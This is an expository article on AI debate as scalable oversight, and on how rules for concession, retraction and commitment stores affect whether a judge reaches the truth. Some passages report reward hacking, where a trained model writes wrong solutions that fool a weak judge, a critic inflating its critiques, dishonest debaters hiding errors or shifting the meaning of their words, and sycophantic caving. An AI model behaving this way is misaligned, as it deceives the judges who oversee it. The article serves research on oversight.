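# Concession Rules and Commitment Tracking in AI Debate

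## Debate as oversight, and two ways concession can fail

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge decides which one is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI.

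Debaters make mistakes, so one of them will eventually face an objection it cannot answer. The rules may let it accept the objection and continue, make it lose immediately, or let it change sides. The judge may endorse a false answer if debaters concede too easily, because nobody is left to oppose it. But if they never concede, the judge has to settle every dispute alone, and debate should spare the judge that work.

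### Why a weak judge needs help

Developers train AI models partly on feedback. A person or another model rates the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more frequent. This works as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that once a system matches or exceeds people across many tasks, people may be unable to efficiently judge its answers, or even its justifications for them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving such a system accurate feedback.

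In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured how a weak judge fails in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that judged each solution. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge worked alone, rewards kept climbing while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

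In other runs, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and received the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers, but accuracy held up as training went on. That matters more than the peak when nobody has an answer key, because nobody can tell when to stop training. The critic could also mislead the judge. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem until the researchers capped their length.

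Human judges also seem to do better with two opposed advisers than with one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

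Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to about 79%, a change that fell just short of statistical significance. The set-up also bears directly on concession, because Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words.

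### The debate game

The simplest version of the game in Irving and colleagues has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

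The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. So the 2018 game already allows a debater to concede the whole question, but a debater who merely switches to a different argument loses.

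Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward after considering whether to reward both debaters when both behave honestly. They decided that this would make things worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty in advance on which to base the reward, and the two debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all lies. The drawback of the zero-sum design is that a debater who concedes the question also gives up the reward.

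The case for debate as oversight depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they hope training will settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since a lie would only give the opponent something to expose.

Counting prime numbers shows why one might believe this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and the judge cannot recount them. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after a modest number of rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Alice has to keep all her false counts consistent,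 while Bob only has to identify a false one in each round. Each time Bob picks one half, he tacitly accepts Alice's count for the other. The judge never checks these undisputed counts, which is largely how debate saves the judge work.

The mathematical counterpart assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only the questions in the class P, but with the debate it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

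Real debaters do not play perfectly, and in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument containing an error that neither side can find. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but identifying which would require progress on factoring the number. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano report that people could construct arguments of this kind, less artificial than the RSA one, for every physics question they were studying. A rule that treats failure to find a flaw as acceptance would then count against the honest debater.

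A good refutation helps only if the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems. The critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution but could not switch position mid-round. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony, and debate made no measurable difference.

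### Concession, retraction and their failures

A *concession* is a debater's acceptance of a claim made by the opponent, on one point or on the whole question. A *retraction* is a debater's withdrawal of something it earlier asserted or conceded. Both act on the debater's *commitments*, the statements to which others may hold it because of what it has said, whether or not it believes them. (Formal theories of dialogue keep these on a public list, the commitment store.)

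The difficulty is older than AI debate. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, a study in argumentation theory, Krabbe (1999) observes that a discussant can wreck a discussion by admitting a premise and then retracting it after the other side has built a case on it. But a dispute ends in agreement only if someone gives something up, and a person who never retracts when faced with a cogent argument is hardly reasonable.

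A rule for AI debate works if it helps the judge reach the correct answer. A protocol is *truth-tracking* to the extent that its verdicts tend to be correct, and researchers measure this by judge accuracy on questions whose answers they know. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges vote on whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On 291 cases that he could follow throughout, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Deference to the group does not explain all of the rise in agreement, since asking the judges to look again without seeing their peers' responses produced about four-fifths of it on a closely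 matched set of cases. The study used panels of judges rather than opposed debaters, but it shows that agreement among models can rise sharply with almost no change in accuracy.

Concession can fail in two directions. *Caving* is giving up a correct claim without a good reason. *Entrenchment* is holding on to a wrong claim after the opponent has refuted it. Two rates help to measure them:

- the false-side concession rate, *r*, is how often a debater concedes when its claim is wrong;
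- the true-side concession rate, *w*, is how often a debater concedes when its claim is right.

A good debater has a high *r* and a low *w*. The match with caving and entrenchment is close but not exact, because a debater can fail to concede a wrong claim that nobody has yet refuted, and can give up a correct one because an objection looked sound.

The gap between the two rates makes a concession informative. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let pairs of models change their answers as they argued over difficult exam questions. They classified each turn as persistence (right and stays), recovery (wrong and changes), overthinking (right and changes) or stubbornness (wrong and stays). From their counts, we can calculate *r* as recovery divided by recovery plus stubbornness, and *w* as overthinking divided by overthinking plus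 persistence. For Kimi K2 Thinking, *r* is about 48% per turn and *w* is about 27%. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rates are about 87% and 86%.

GPT-4o's concessions don't help a judge decide which side is right, even though its first figure alone makes it look open-minded. If the judge starts out thinking either side is equally likely to be right, a debater's concession changes the probability that the debater was wrong from 50% to *r*/(*r* + *w*). This is 64% for Kimi but still 50% for GPT-4o.

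Other work has found that models often cave, though mostly in discussions among models without a separate judge. When three copies of a small model disagreed, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the copy with the right verdict gave in to its peers' wrong reasoning in 35 to 40% of cases. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) tracks nearly the same quantity as *w* under the name negative agreement rate, and links it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing in order to please. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt that set out a payoff for correct answers did not reduce the number of switches from correct to incorrect.

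### One function, four moves

A small example makes the choices easier to see. The following function should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The judge must decide whether the function is correct for every non-empty list of integers. Alice says it is, but Bob gives the counterexample [-3, -1]. The running maximum, `best`, starts at 0, and neither number is greater than 0, so the function returns 0 instead of -1. Bob is right, because Alice's claim covered every list and one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

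Bob wrongly adds that the function also fails on lists with duplicates. Alice shows the judge that on [4, 4] the first 4 replaces the 0, the second changes nothing, and the function correctly returns 4. At least four things can happen next.

**Bob withdraws only the duplicates point.** He retracts one claim and keeps the counterexample, which never depended on it. The judge has less to check and the correct answer is still standing. Yet the 2018 proposal could punish Bob even so. Irving and colleagues want it to be sufficient for a debater to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has given, and a judge who applied that mechanically would hand Alice the win for a false answer. (A perfect player would not have brought up duplicates at all.)

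**Bob concedes everything.** After losing the argument about duplicates, he says that Alice was right and the function is correct. The list [-3, -1] is still a counterexample, but nobody is arguing it anymore. If the rules treat his concession as final, the verdict is automatically wrong. If the judge may weigh it as evidence, the verdict will be right only if the judge goes back and runs the counterexample.

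**Alice refuses to yield.** She repeats that the function is correct, or says that 0 is a sensible result for a list of negative numbers. With six lines of code, this should fool no one. But if she did the same with a program of ten thousand lines, where the judge cannot trace the faulty case, the judge would have no easy way to choose between two confident debaters.

**Alice says she meant non-negative integers all along.** Her new claim is true, because the function is correct for every non-empty list of non-negative integers. But it is a different claim, and she has retracted the old one while calling the change a clarification. Barnes and Christiano saw this tactic in debates between people, where a dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater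 that was saved when the statement was made and has not seen the rest of the debate. Bob could ask the earlier Alice whether "integers" includes -3.

Krabbe suggests that even a permissive discussion between people should make retraction "just a bit costly". In AI debate, the penalty could range from a note on the record to the loss of the whole debate. Protocols differ in which moves they allow Alice and Bob and in how they penalize those moves. Some forbid concession, some would allow it claim by claim on a record, and some let debaters change their answer outright.

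## How dialogue games record and release commitments

Philosophers wrote rules for conceding and withdrawing claims long before anyone trained AI systems to debate. A dialogue game is a formal system that fixes which moves the parties may make, how each move changes their commitments, and when the dialogue ends. Most of these games have no judge, so a dispute ends only when one party gives in. Their designers therefore had to decide when a party should be able to give in and what consequences this should have.

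The oldest examples are the medieval disputations known as *obligationes*, in which a respondent agreed to maintain a starting proposition, often a false one, and an opponent put further propositions to him one at a time. The respondent had to concede, deny or doubt each one, and the opponent won by driving him into a contradiction. Under the rules that Walter Burley set out in the early fourteenth century, the respondent conceded whatever followed from the starting proposition and his earlier answers, and denied whatever contradicted them. If a proposition did neither, he answered from his own knowledge, conceding what he knew to be true, denying what he knew to be false and doubting the rest. So a respondent who had accepted "Socrates and Plato are both running" had to concede that Socrates was running, even if he could see Socrates sitting down.

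*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces the modern study of dialogue games to the philosopher Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) and his 1971 article on mathematical models of dialogue.

### Commitment stores

Hamblin gave each participant a commitment store that both could consult. In the system that Krabbe describes, a participant could remove a statement from his store by declaring "no commitment" to it. If his store held both a statement and its negation, the other side could require him to drop one.

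Prakken illustrates the difference between commitment and belief with a defendant who pleads innocence though he knows he is guilty. Venant and Asher (2015), in *Dynamics of Public Commitments in Dialogue*, use the distinction to explain why people talk to opponents they do not trust. When neither side believes the other, a message cannot change anyone's beliefs, but it still changes the speaker's commitments. Someone who expects a housemate to lie may still ask him who ate the cookies, in order to confront him with the answer later. Tracking commitments suits AI debate because a judge cannot see what a model believes but can read what it has said.

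Dialogue games differ on whether a hearer's silence commits them to a claim. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, a claim enters both the speaker's store and the hearer's, and it stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges it. Bob's silence about the undisputed counts in the prime-counting debate works similarly. Prakken calls Mackenzie's rule nonstandard. Under the usual rules, a claim enters only the speaker's store, and the hearer must concede it explicitly. These rules are safer for a debater who suspects an error and cannot find it, but they leave the judge with more unsettled claims.

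People can disagree about what belongs in a commitment store even when they have a complete transcript. In one of Venant and Asher's examples, a speaker says that the shop will be closed by the time he gets back from his piano lesson, and that there is no more beer. The listener refuses to fetch any. The speaker protests that he never asked, and the listener insists that he did. Venant and Asher let an ambiguous remark create several alternative commitments, and they take the listener's reply to commit him to one reading. In their first model, the speaker's protest made the listener's commitments inconsistent, even though the listener had understood the remark reasonably. They built a second model to handle such disputes. Alice's late explanation that by "integers" she meant non-negative integers raises the same problem. If her store holds only her words, the judge cannot tell from it whether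 she has retracted anything.

Retracting a claim removes it from the speaker's commitment store, but not from the record of what was said. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, point out that someone who says Albert will arrive in fifteen minutes, and then takes it back, cannot deny having said it. They also regard a retraction as a proposal that others may reject. For example, if Shannon bets sixpence that it will rain and Raymond accepts, he can tell her it is too late to take the bet back once she has looked at the forecast. In the formal games, by contrast, a permitted retraction takes effect without anyone's consent. An AI debate could keep the full transcript alongside the current stores and let the judge refuse a retraction that comes too late.

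Some games also keep a question store, which lists the premises that still need proof. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) describe such games in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, as predecessors of their own game for medical experts who must agree on a recommendation. A judge could use such a list to see which premises remain open.

### What a speaker may withdraw

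Krabbe points out that Hamblin's system allowed both participants to keep retracting commitments forever. Krabbe and Douglas Walton addressed this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe's later article explains and extends their answer. In their account, how easily a speaker may withdraw a commitment depends on the kind of commitment and the kind of dialogue.

Their basic distinction is between an assertion and a mere concession. Anyone who asserts a statement must defend it when challenged. Someone who merely concedes it lets the other side use it in an argument but has no duty to defend it. In Krabbe's running example, Peter says that the fine skating weather will last, and Olga concedes that the almanac is right. Peter cannot then ask her why she thinks so, because she never offered to prove it. A speaker can also withdraw an assertion but still concede the statement. An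 AI debater could do this to stop defending a minor point that it has no reason to dispute.

Krabbe divides concessions further by how hard they are to take back:

| Commitment | Must the speaker defend it? | May the speaker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes, if challenged | Yes, without giving a reason, but other commitments may go with it |
| Free concession | No | Yes, without giving a reason, if the dialogue is permissive |
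| Presumption | No | Only with a justification |
| Principle | No | Not during this dialogue |
| Axiom | No | Only by abandoning the dialogue |

An axiom is something both sides have agreed to accept throughout. A principle binds one participant, and it may come from what Walton and Krabbe call a *dark-side* commitment, a view that a participant has not stated in the dialogue, and may not be aware of holding, but that others can infer from background or behaviour. Commitments that a speaker openly takes on are *light-side*. For example, Peter might remind Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely. If she admits it, her trust becomes a light-side commitment, and under one possible rule she cannot withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue.

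Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his analysis because they are hard to model computationally. They would also be awkward in AI debate, because a debater could insist that its opponent "really" accepts some premise and the judge could not check this against the record.

Withdrawing one statement often means withdrawing others. Suppose Peter expects good skating weather because John says the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac's value, Peter gives it up and cites weather reports instead. Olga then has no reason to ask whether John is trustworthy, because his word mattered only as part of the argument from the almanac. Krabbe's rule therefore removes all the reasons used together with the withdrawn one, as well as any Peter gave to support it. The claim about the weather stays because Peter has a new argument for it. If he withdrew that claim, he would lose at least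 this part of the dialogue.

Similarly, the other party must concede an argument's conclusion if she concedes all its premises, including the unstated ones. If Olga wants to reject the conclusion, she has to give up a premise. If Peter has supported that premise with a further argument, she also has to give up a premise of that argument, and so on for each supporting argument. This makes some concessions "sticky", in Krabbe's word. The premise Olga wants to drop may be a presumption, which she can withdraw only with a justification, or an assertion that one of her own arguments needs.

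### Strict rules inside a permissive dialogue

Walton and Krabbe describe a permissive and a rigorous form of persuasion dialogue. The permissive form lets people explore a complicated disagreement and change their minds, but it still constrains how they reply. In Prakken's account of the rules, participants must answer every move in the previous turn except concessions, and must concede or challenge each premise of an argument. The dialogue ends after a fixed number of turns. If by then neither side has conceded one of the other's assertions or withdrawn one of its own, nobody wins.

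The rigorous form is narrower and deals with what follows from things a participant has already accepted. It allows no retraction except one that ends the dialogue.

Krabbe proposes placing rigorous dialogues inside a permissive one. Suppose one participant refuses to concede a point that, according to the other, already follows from his position. The other may then demand a rigorous subdialogue on that point alone. If she wins, he must concede the point, and if she loses, the permissive dialogue resumes where it stopped. After the subdialogue, he may withdraw the new concession only if he also withdraws at least one of the earlier concessions that she used to win.

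In the largest-number dispute, Alice might accept that `best` starts at 0, that it changes only when the loop meets a larger number, and that neither -3 nor -1 is larger than 0. If she still denied that the function returns 0 on that list, Bob could demand a strict subdialogue and would win it. Alice could avoid losing only by rejecting a line of code that everyone can read. A strict subdialogue works well when someone accepts the premises but refuses the conclusion. It helps Bob much less when Alice has not yet accepted the premises he needs, which might happen if the program were ten thousand lines long.

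### Prakken's persuasion game

Walton and Krabbe's permissive system lets a participant challenge the premises of an argument but not answer it with a counterargument. Many later systems do allow this. Prakken's survey reduces the literature to six common moves, with the following replies and effects:

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
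| claim *p* | Asserts *p* | why *p*; claim not-*p*; concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | Asks for reasons for *p* | *p* since *S*; retract *p* | None |
| *p* since *S* | Gives the reasons *S* for *p* | why, or concede, any reason in *S* | Adds *S* and, in some systems, *p* |
| concede *p* | Admits *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | Declares no commitment to *p* | None | Removes *p* |
| question *p* | Asks for the other's view of *p* | claim *p*; claim not-*p*; retract *p* | None |

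*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) builds a game from five of these moves, leaving out *question*. Other researchers have since run its rules with language models. The proponent defends a claim, and the opponent disputes it. A player may answer an argument with a counterargument that defeats it, but may not answer a claim with the opposite claim. In every reply, players must identify the earlier move they are answering and either attack it with a challenge or an argument, or surrender to it with a concession or a retraction. Nobody can attack a surrender, and a player who has surrendered a point cannot later revive the attack they gave up. Players can retract a statement only when the other side has asked why they hold it.

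In the philosophical literature, a two-person game usually ends when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Prakken saw that a stubborn player could avoid losing under this rule by holding out until the other got tired and agreed to stop. So his game has a current winner after every move. A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is *out*. Otherwise it is out. An unanswered move is therefore in. The proponent is winning whenever the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is.

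Each player has a burden to respond. If Alice claims that her function works and Bob asks why, she is losing until she gives a reason. Once she does, Bob is losing until he attacks it. Formally, the game ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move. Prakken expects that in practice people will usually agree to stop, and whoever is winning at that point wins the game.

The basic version lets the players digress, so Prakken adds a stricter one in which every reply must be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes who is winning, and the turn passes as soon as it does. These rules still let a player ask "why?" about every new premise indefinitely. One remedy he mentions is a third party who can reverse the burden of proof, so that the player who challenged a statement must argue against it. In AI debate, the judge could take that role.

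### The largest-number dispute, move by move

The largest-number example fits the basic version of Prakken's game. Five short labels stand for the statements:

- *correct*: the function returns the largest number for every non-empty list of integers;
- *loop*: the loop replaces `best` whenever it meets a larger number;
- *negatives*: on [-3, -1] the function returns 0;
- *duplicates*: the function fails on every list that contains duplicates;
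- *fours*: on [4, 4] the function returns 4.

Alice is the proponent. The number in brackets shows which move each reply answers.

| Move | Alice's store afterwards | Bob's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: claim *correct* | *correct* | empty |
| 2. Bob: why *correct*? (1) | *correct* | empty |
| 3. Alice: *correct* since *loop* (2) | *correct*, *loop* | empty |
| 4. Bob: not *correct* since *negatives* (3) | *correct*, *loop* | not *correct*, *negatives* |
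| 5. Bob: not *correct* since *duplicates* (3) | *correct*, *loop* | not *correct*, *negatives*, *duplicates* |
| 6. Alice: why *duplicates*? (5) | *correct*, *loop* | not *correct*, *negatives*, *duplicates* |
| 7. Alice: not *duplicates* since *fours* (5) | *correct*, *loop*, not *duplicates*, *fours* | not *correct*, *negatives*, *duplicates* |
| 8. Bob: retract *duplicates* (6) | *correct*, *loop*, not *duplicates*, *fours* | not *correct*, *negatives* |
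| 9. Bob: concede not *duplicates* (7) | *correct*, *loop*, not *duplicates*, *fours* | not *correct*, *negatives*, not *duplicates* |
| 10. Alice: retract *correct* (2) | *loop*, not *duplicates*, *fours* | not *correct*, *negatives*, not *duplicates* |

Bob is ahead from move 4 onward. Alice refutes his argument about duplicates at move 7, but nobody has answered the counterexample, so her opening claim is still defeated. Bob can withdraw his mistake without weakening the rest of his case. Alice withdraws only *correct*, and her true statement about the loop stays in her commitment store.

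Bob can legally retract his claim only because Alice challenges it at move 6, before refuting it. Without her challenge, he could still concede that she was right about duplicates, but a concession only adds to a commitment store, so his store would then contain both *duplicates* and its negation. A protocol for AI debate would work better if it let a debater withdraw a claim as soon as the opponent has refuted it.

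Krabbe's rule about connected reasons also affects move 8. The rule, as he and Walton first wrote it, did not allow for a speaker with two independent arguments for the same conclusion. Read literally, it could have made Bob give up the counterexample along with the duplicates. After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe restricted the rule to reasons that depend on one another. Software that tracks commitments would therefore need to record which of a debater's reasons depend on one another, as well as what the debater has said.

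The relevance rule would have prevented Bob's mistake. He was already winning after move 4, so the turn would have passed to Alice before he could mention duplicates.

Suppose that at move 10 Bob concedes *correct* in reply to Alice's opening claim. She wins at once, because a move is "in" once the other side surrenders to it, even if attacks against it still stand. Bob's unrefuted counterexample is still in his commitment store. Prakken discusses an optional rule that every move must leave the speaker's store consistent. This rule would have blocked the concession, because Bob is still committed to the claim that the function is incorrect.

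### What a win proves

Prakken proves that, under certain conditions, the proponent is currently winning if and only if the dialogue contains a justified argument for the main claim. An argument is justified if its defender has a winning strategy when the two sides exchange arguments and counterarguments built from the available premises. These are the premises of defended arguments, in which no statement has been retracted and every challenged premise has been supported. Prakken calls one direction soundness (a winning proponent has a justified argument) and the other fairness (a proponent with a justified argument is winning).

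The proof needs three conditions. The dialogue must be finite. The players must have made every relevant counterargument that the premises in the dialogue allow, a condition Prakken calls quite strong. And the dialogue must contain no concessions or retractions, since a player might give in without having to, as Bob does at move 10. The theorem therefore covers how debaters argue but not whether they are right to concede or retract.

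The theorem also guarantees nothing about the world outside the dialogue. Suppose neither player had thought of negative numbers. Alice would have claimed *correct* and supported it with *loop*, and Bob would have had only his bad argument about duplicates, which she refutes. Nothing in the dialogue would have counted against her, so she would have won and the theorem would have held. Such a protocol can track the truth only if the debaters find the arguments that matter and the premises remaining at the end are true.

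The consistency rule that blocks Bob's surrender can also stop a player from making a move that should win him the game. Prakken gives a case in which a player supports a claim with one reason, meets a challenge, and switches to a better reason without formally withdrawing the old one. The opponent then builds a counterargument on the negation of the old reason. The player has a good answer, but it uses that same negation as a premise, so giving it would make his commitments inconsistent while the old reason is still in his store. Under the strict relevance rule he cannot retract the old reason either, because doing so would not affect who is winning. Debaters who have to stay consistent therefore need a way to retract claims they have abandoned, even when nobody is still arguing about them.

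### When an agent should concede

The rules so far fix what a concession does, but leave each player to decide when to make one. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, turn that decision into a rule as well. Their agents reason from their own beliefs together with whatever the other agent has committed itself to. An argument for *p* is a minimal, consistent set of such statements that implies *p*, and it is as strong as its weakest premise. After the other agent has asserted *p*:

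- a *credulous* agent can accept *p* if it can build any argument for it;
- a *cautious* agent can accept *p* if it can build an argument for it and cannot build a stronger one for not-*p*;
- a *sceptical* agent can accept *p* if it can build an acceptable argument for it, roughly one that withstands or has an answer to every argument against its premises.

Credulous agents can accept everything that cautious and sceptical agents can, and more. Neither cautious nor sceptical agents are stricter in every case. A cautious agent looks only for a stronger argument against *p* itself, so it may accept *p* on the basis of a premise that another argument undermines, a problem a sceptical agent would notice. But if a still stronger argument refutes the stronger argument against *p*, the sceptical agent can accept *p* while the cautious agent cannot.

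*On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) defines the persuasion protocol in which agents apply these rules. One agent asserts *p*, and the other must accept *p* if its attitude allows. Otherwise, the second agent asserts not-*p* if it is entitled to, or challenges *p* if it is not. After a challenge, the first agent states its support for *p*, and the second responds to each premise in the same way. The protocol has no move for retraction, and an agent that cannot make the required move loses.

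In one of Prakken's examples, the result depends on Black's attitude to accepting claims. White believes *q*, and also that *q* implies *p*. Black believes not-*p*, but on weaker grounds, so their combined beliefs favour *p*. White claims *p*. If Black is credulous, it must concede immediately. If Black is cautious or sceptical, and gives little weight to White's bare claim, it replies with not-*p*. White asks why, and Black can only repeat not-*p* as its own support. A ban on repetition then ends the dialogue without agreement, before White can mention *q*. The credulous agent does accept *p*, but only by luck, since it has not heard White's reasons either.

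In another of his examples, White believes *p* and Black has no beliefs. Black must concede *p* under all three attitudes, because Black can reason from White's claim and knows nothing that counts against it. So a sceptical agent resists a false claim only if it has information of its own or refuses to treat the opponent's word as evidence.

The same goes for Alice. If she were credulous, she would cave by conceding Bob's mistaken point about duplicates merely because he had asserted it, and she would accept the true counterexample just as readily. If she were cautious or sceptical and trusted the result on [4, 4] more than Bob's word, she would keep her position on duplicates. But if she also trusted her general argument about the loop more than the result on [-3, -1], she would keep *correct* under either attitude, following the definitions faithfully while entrenched in a false claim.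 The definitions specify when to concede given a ranking of the evidence, but not how to rank it.

A judge also could not enforce such rules from the transcript. Prakken notes that a protocol that refers to private beliefs has no *public semantics*, meaning that which moves are legal depends on more than what the players have said. He reports that some designers include these beliefs in the protocol, so that it enforces rational behaviour as well as orderly dialogue, while others treat them as part of a player's strategy. For AI debaters, only the second approach seems workable at present, so developers must train them to have a good attitude to concession.

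The course of a dialogue also depends on the players' attitudes to asserting, meaning what kind of argument they need before they may claim something. Prakken replays a dispute between Paul and Olga over whether a car with an airbag is safe, using two different attitudes, and neither version ends in agreement. If Olga may assert anything she has an argument for, she has to make a counterclaim immediately, and only she develops her case. Only Paul develops his if Olga needs an acceptable argument, because she can then do no more than challenge him.

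Parsons and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, agents with the same knowledge can reach different results by choosing their moves tactically. They look for ways to prevent this so that one agent cannot mislead another. Their analysis assumes that agents assert only claims they can acceptably support and accept any claim they find acceptably supported. AI debaters with a zero-sum reward have an incentive to violate both assumptions.

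## The case for forbidding concession

If no debater can concede and still win, a protocol doesn't need to rely on the debaters' attitudes to concession. Each debater argues for one answer from its first turn to its last. Under the 2018 rules a debater can still resign, but it loses if it does.

Protocols with fixed sides come in two versions. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and must then stick to them. Most later experiments assign the answers, so one debater has to argue for a wrong one.

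### Why switching counts as defeat

Suppose that in the vacation example Alice changes her answer from Alaska to Hawaii instead of attacking Bob's suggestion of Bali. Bob should then win, even if Hawaii is better than both, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend the rule for debaters that have already learned through training to open with their best argument.

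The rule is strict because the judge reads only a small part of what the debaters could say. If a debater can choose among ten statements at each of six turns, the judge reads one of a million possible debates. When Alice's reply fails, the judge can infer that her other replies would have failed too, since she would otherwise have used one of them. If she could go back and try another reply, one failed reply would tell the judge nothing about the others, and the judge would have to read them all.

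A very short game makes the problem precise. Alice names a destination *x*, Bob names a rival *y*, and the judge can compare any two destinations. Write *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice, as it also does when there is a tie. If Alice has to keep her answer, she can be sure of winning only if

*there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) = 1.*

In other words, she has to name the best destination. If she may replace *x* after hearing *y*, she needs only that

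*for every y, there is an x such that H(x, y) = 1.*

This is always true, because she can copy Bob's answer. She would win no matter what she had said first, so the judge would learn nothing about Alaska from her win.

Debaters can also word their claims so that they are hard to retreat from. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which a critic says that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. By saying "first", the critic accepts every earlier step. If the opponent defends the lemma successfully, the critic can't then claim a mistake elsewhere. The judge has only one inference to check, even if it knows none of the mathematics.

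In the largest-number dispute, Alice retreats by saying she meant non-negative integers all along. The rule forbids this kind of switch. For almost any counterexample Bob finds, she could describe a narrower set of lists that excludes it.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper tested binding claims on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image that was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit at a time, up to four or six in total, and the judge then decided which digit it was. The players couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. One player always argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one.

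Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. It identified 48.2% of the digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The players had no training. Each used a search program that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before every move and could query the judge during the search.

The researchers compared two rules. Under the first, the liar never had to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Under the second, the liar named a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge compared only that digit with the true one. To give the liar its best chance, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They averaged three runs for each false digit so that one lucky run would not help the liar. The table shows how often the honest player won.

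| Pixels | First to move | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to an answer improved the judge's accuracy more when the judge saw fewer pixels. With four pixels, letting the two players choose them raised accuracy by 11.5 points over random pixels, and commitment added another 25.5. With six pixels, the gains were 15.0 and 14.5 points.

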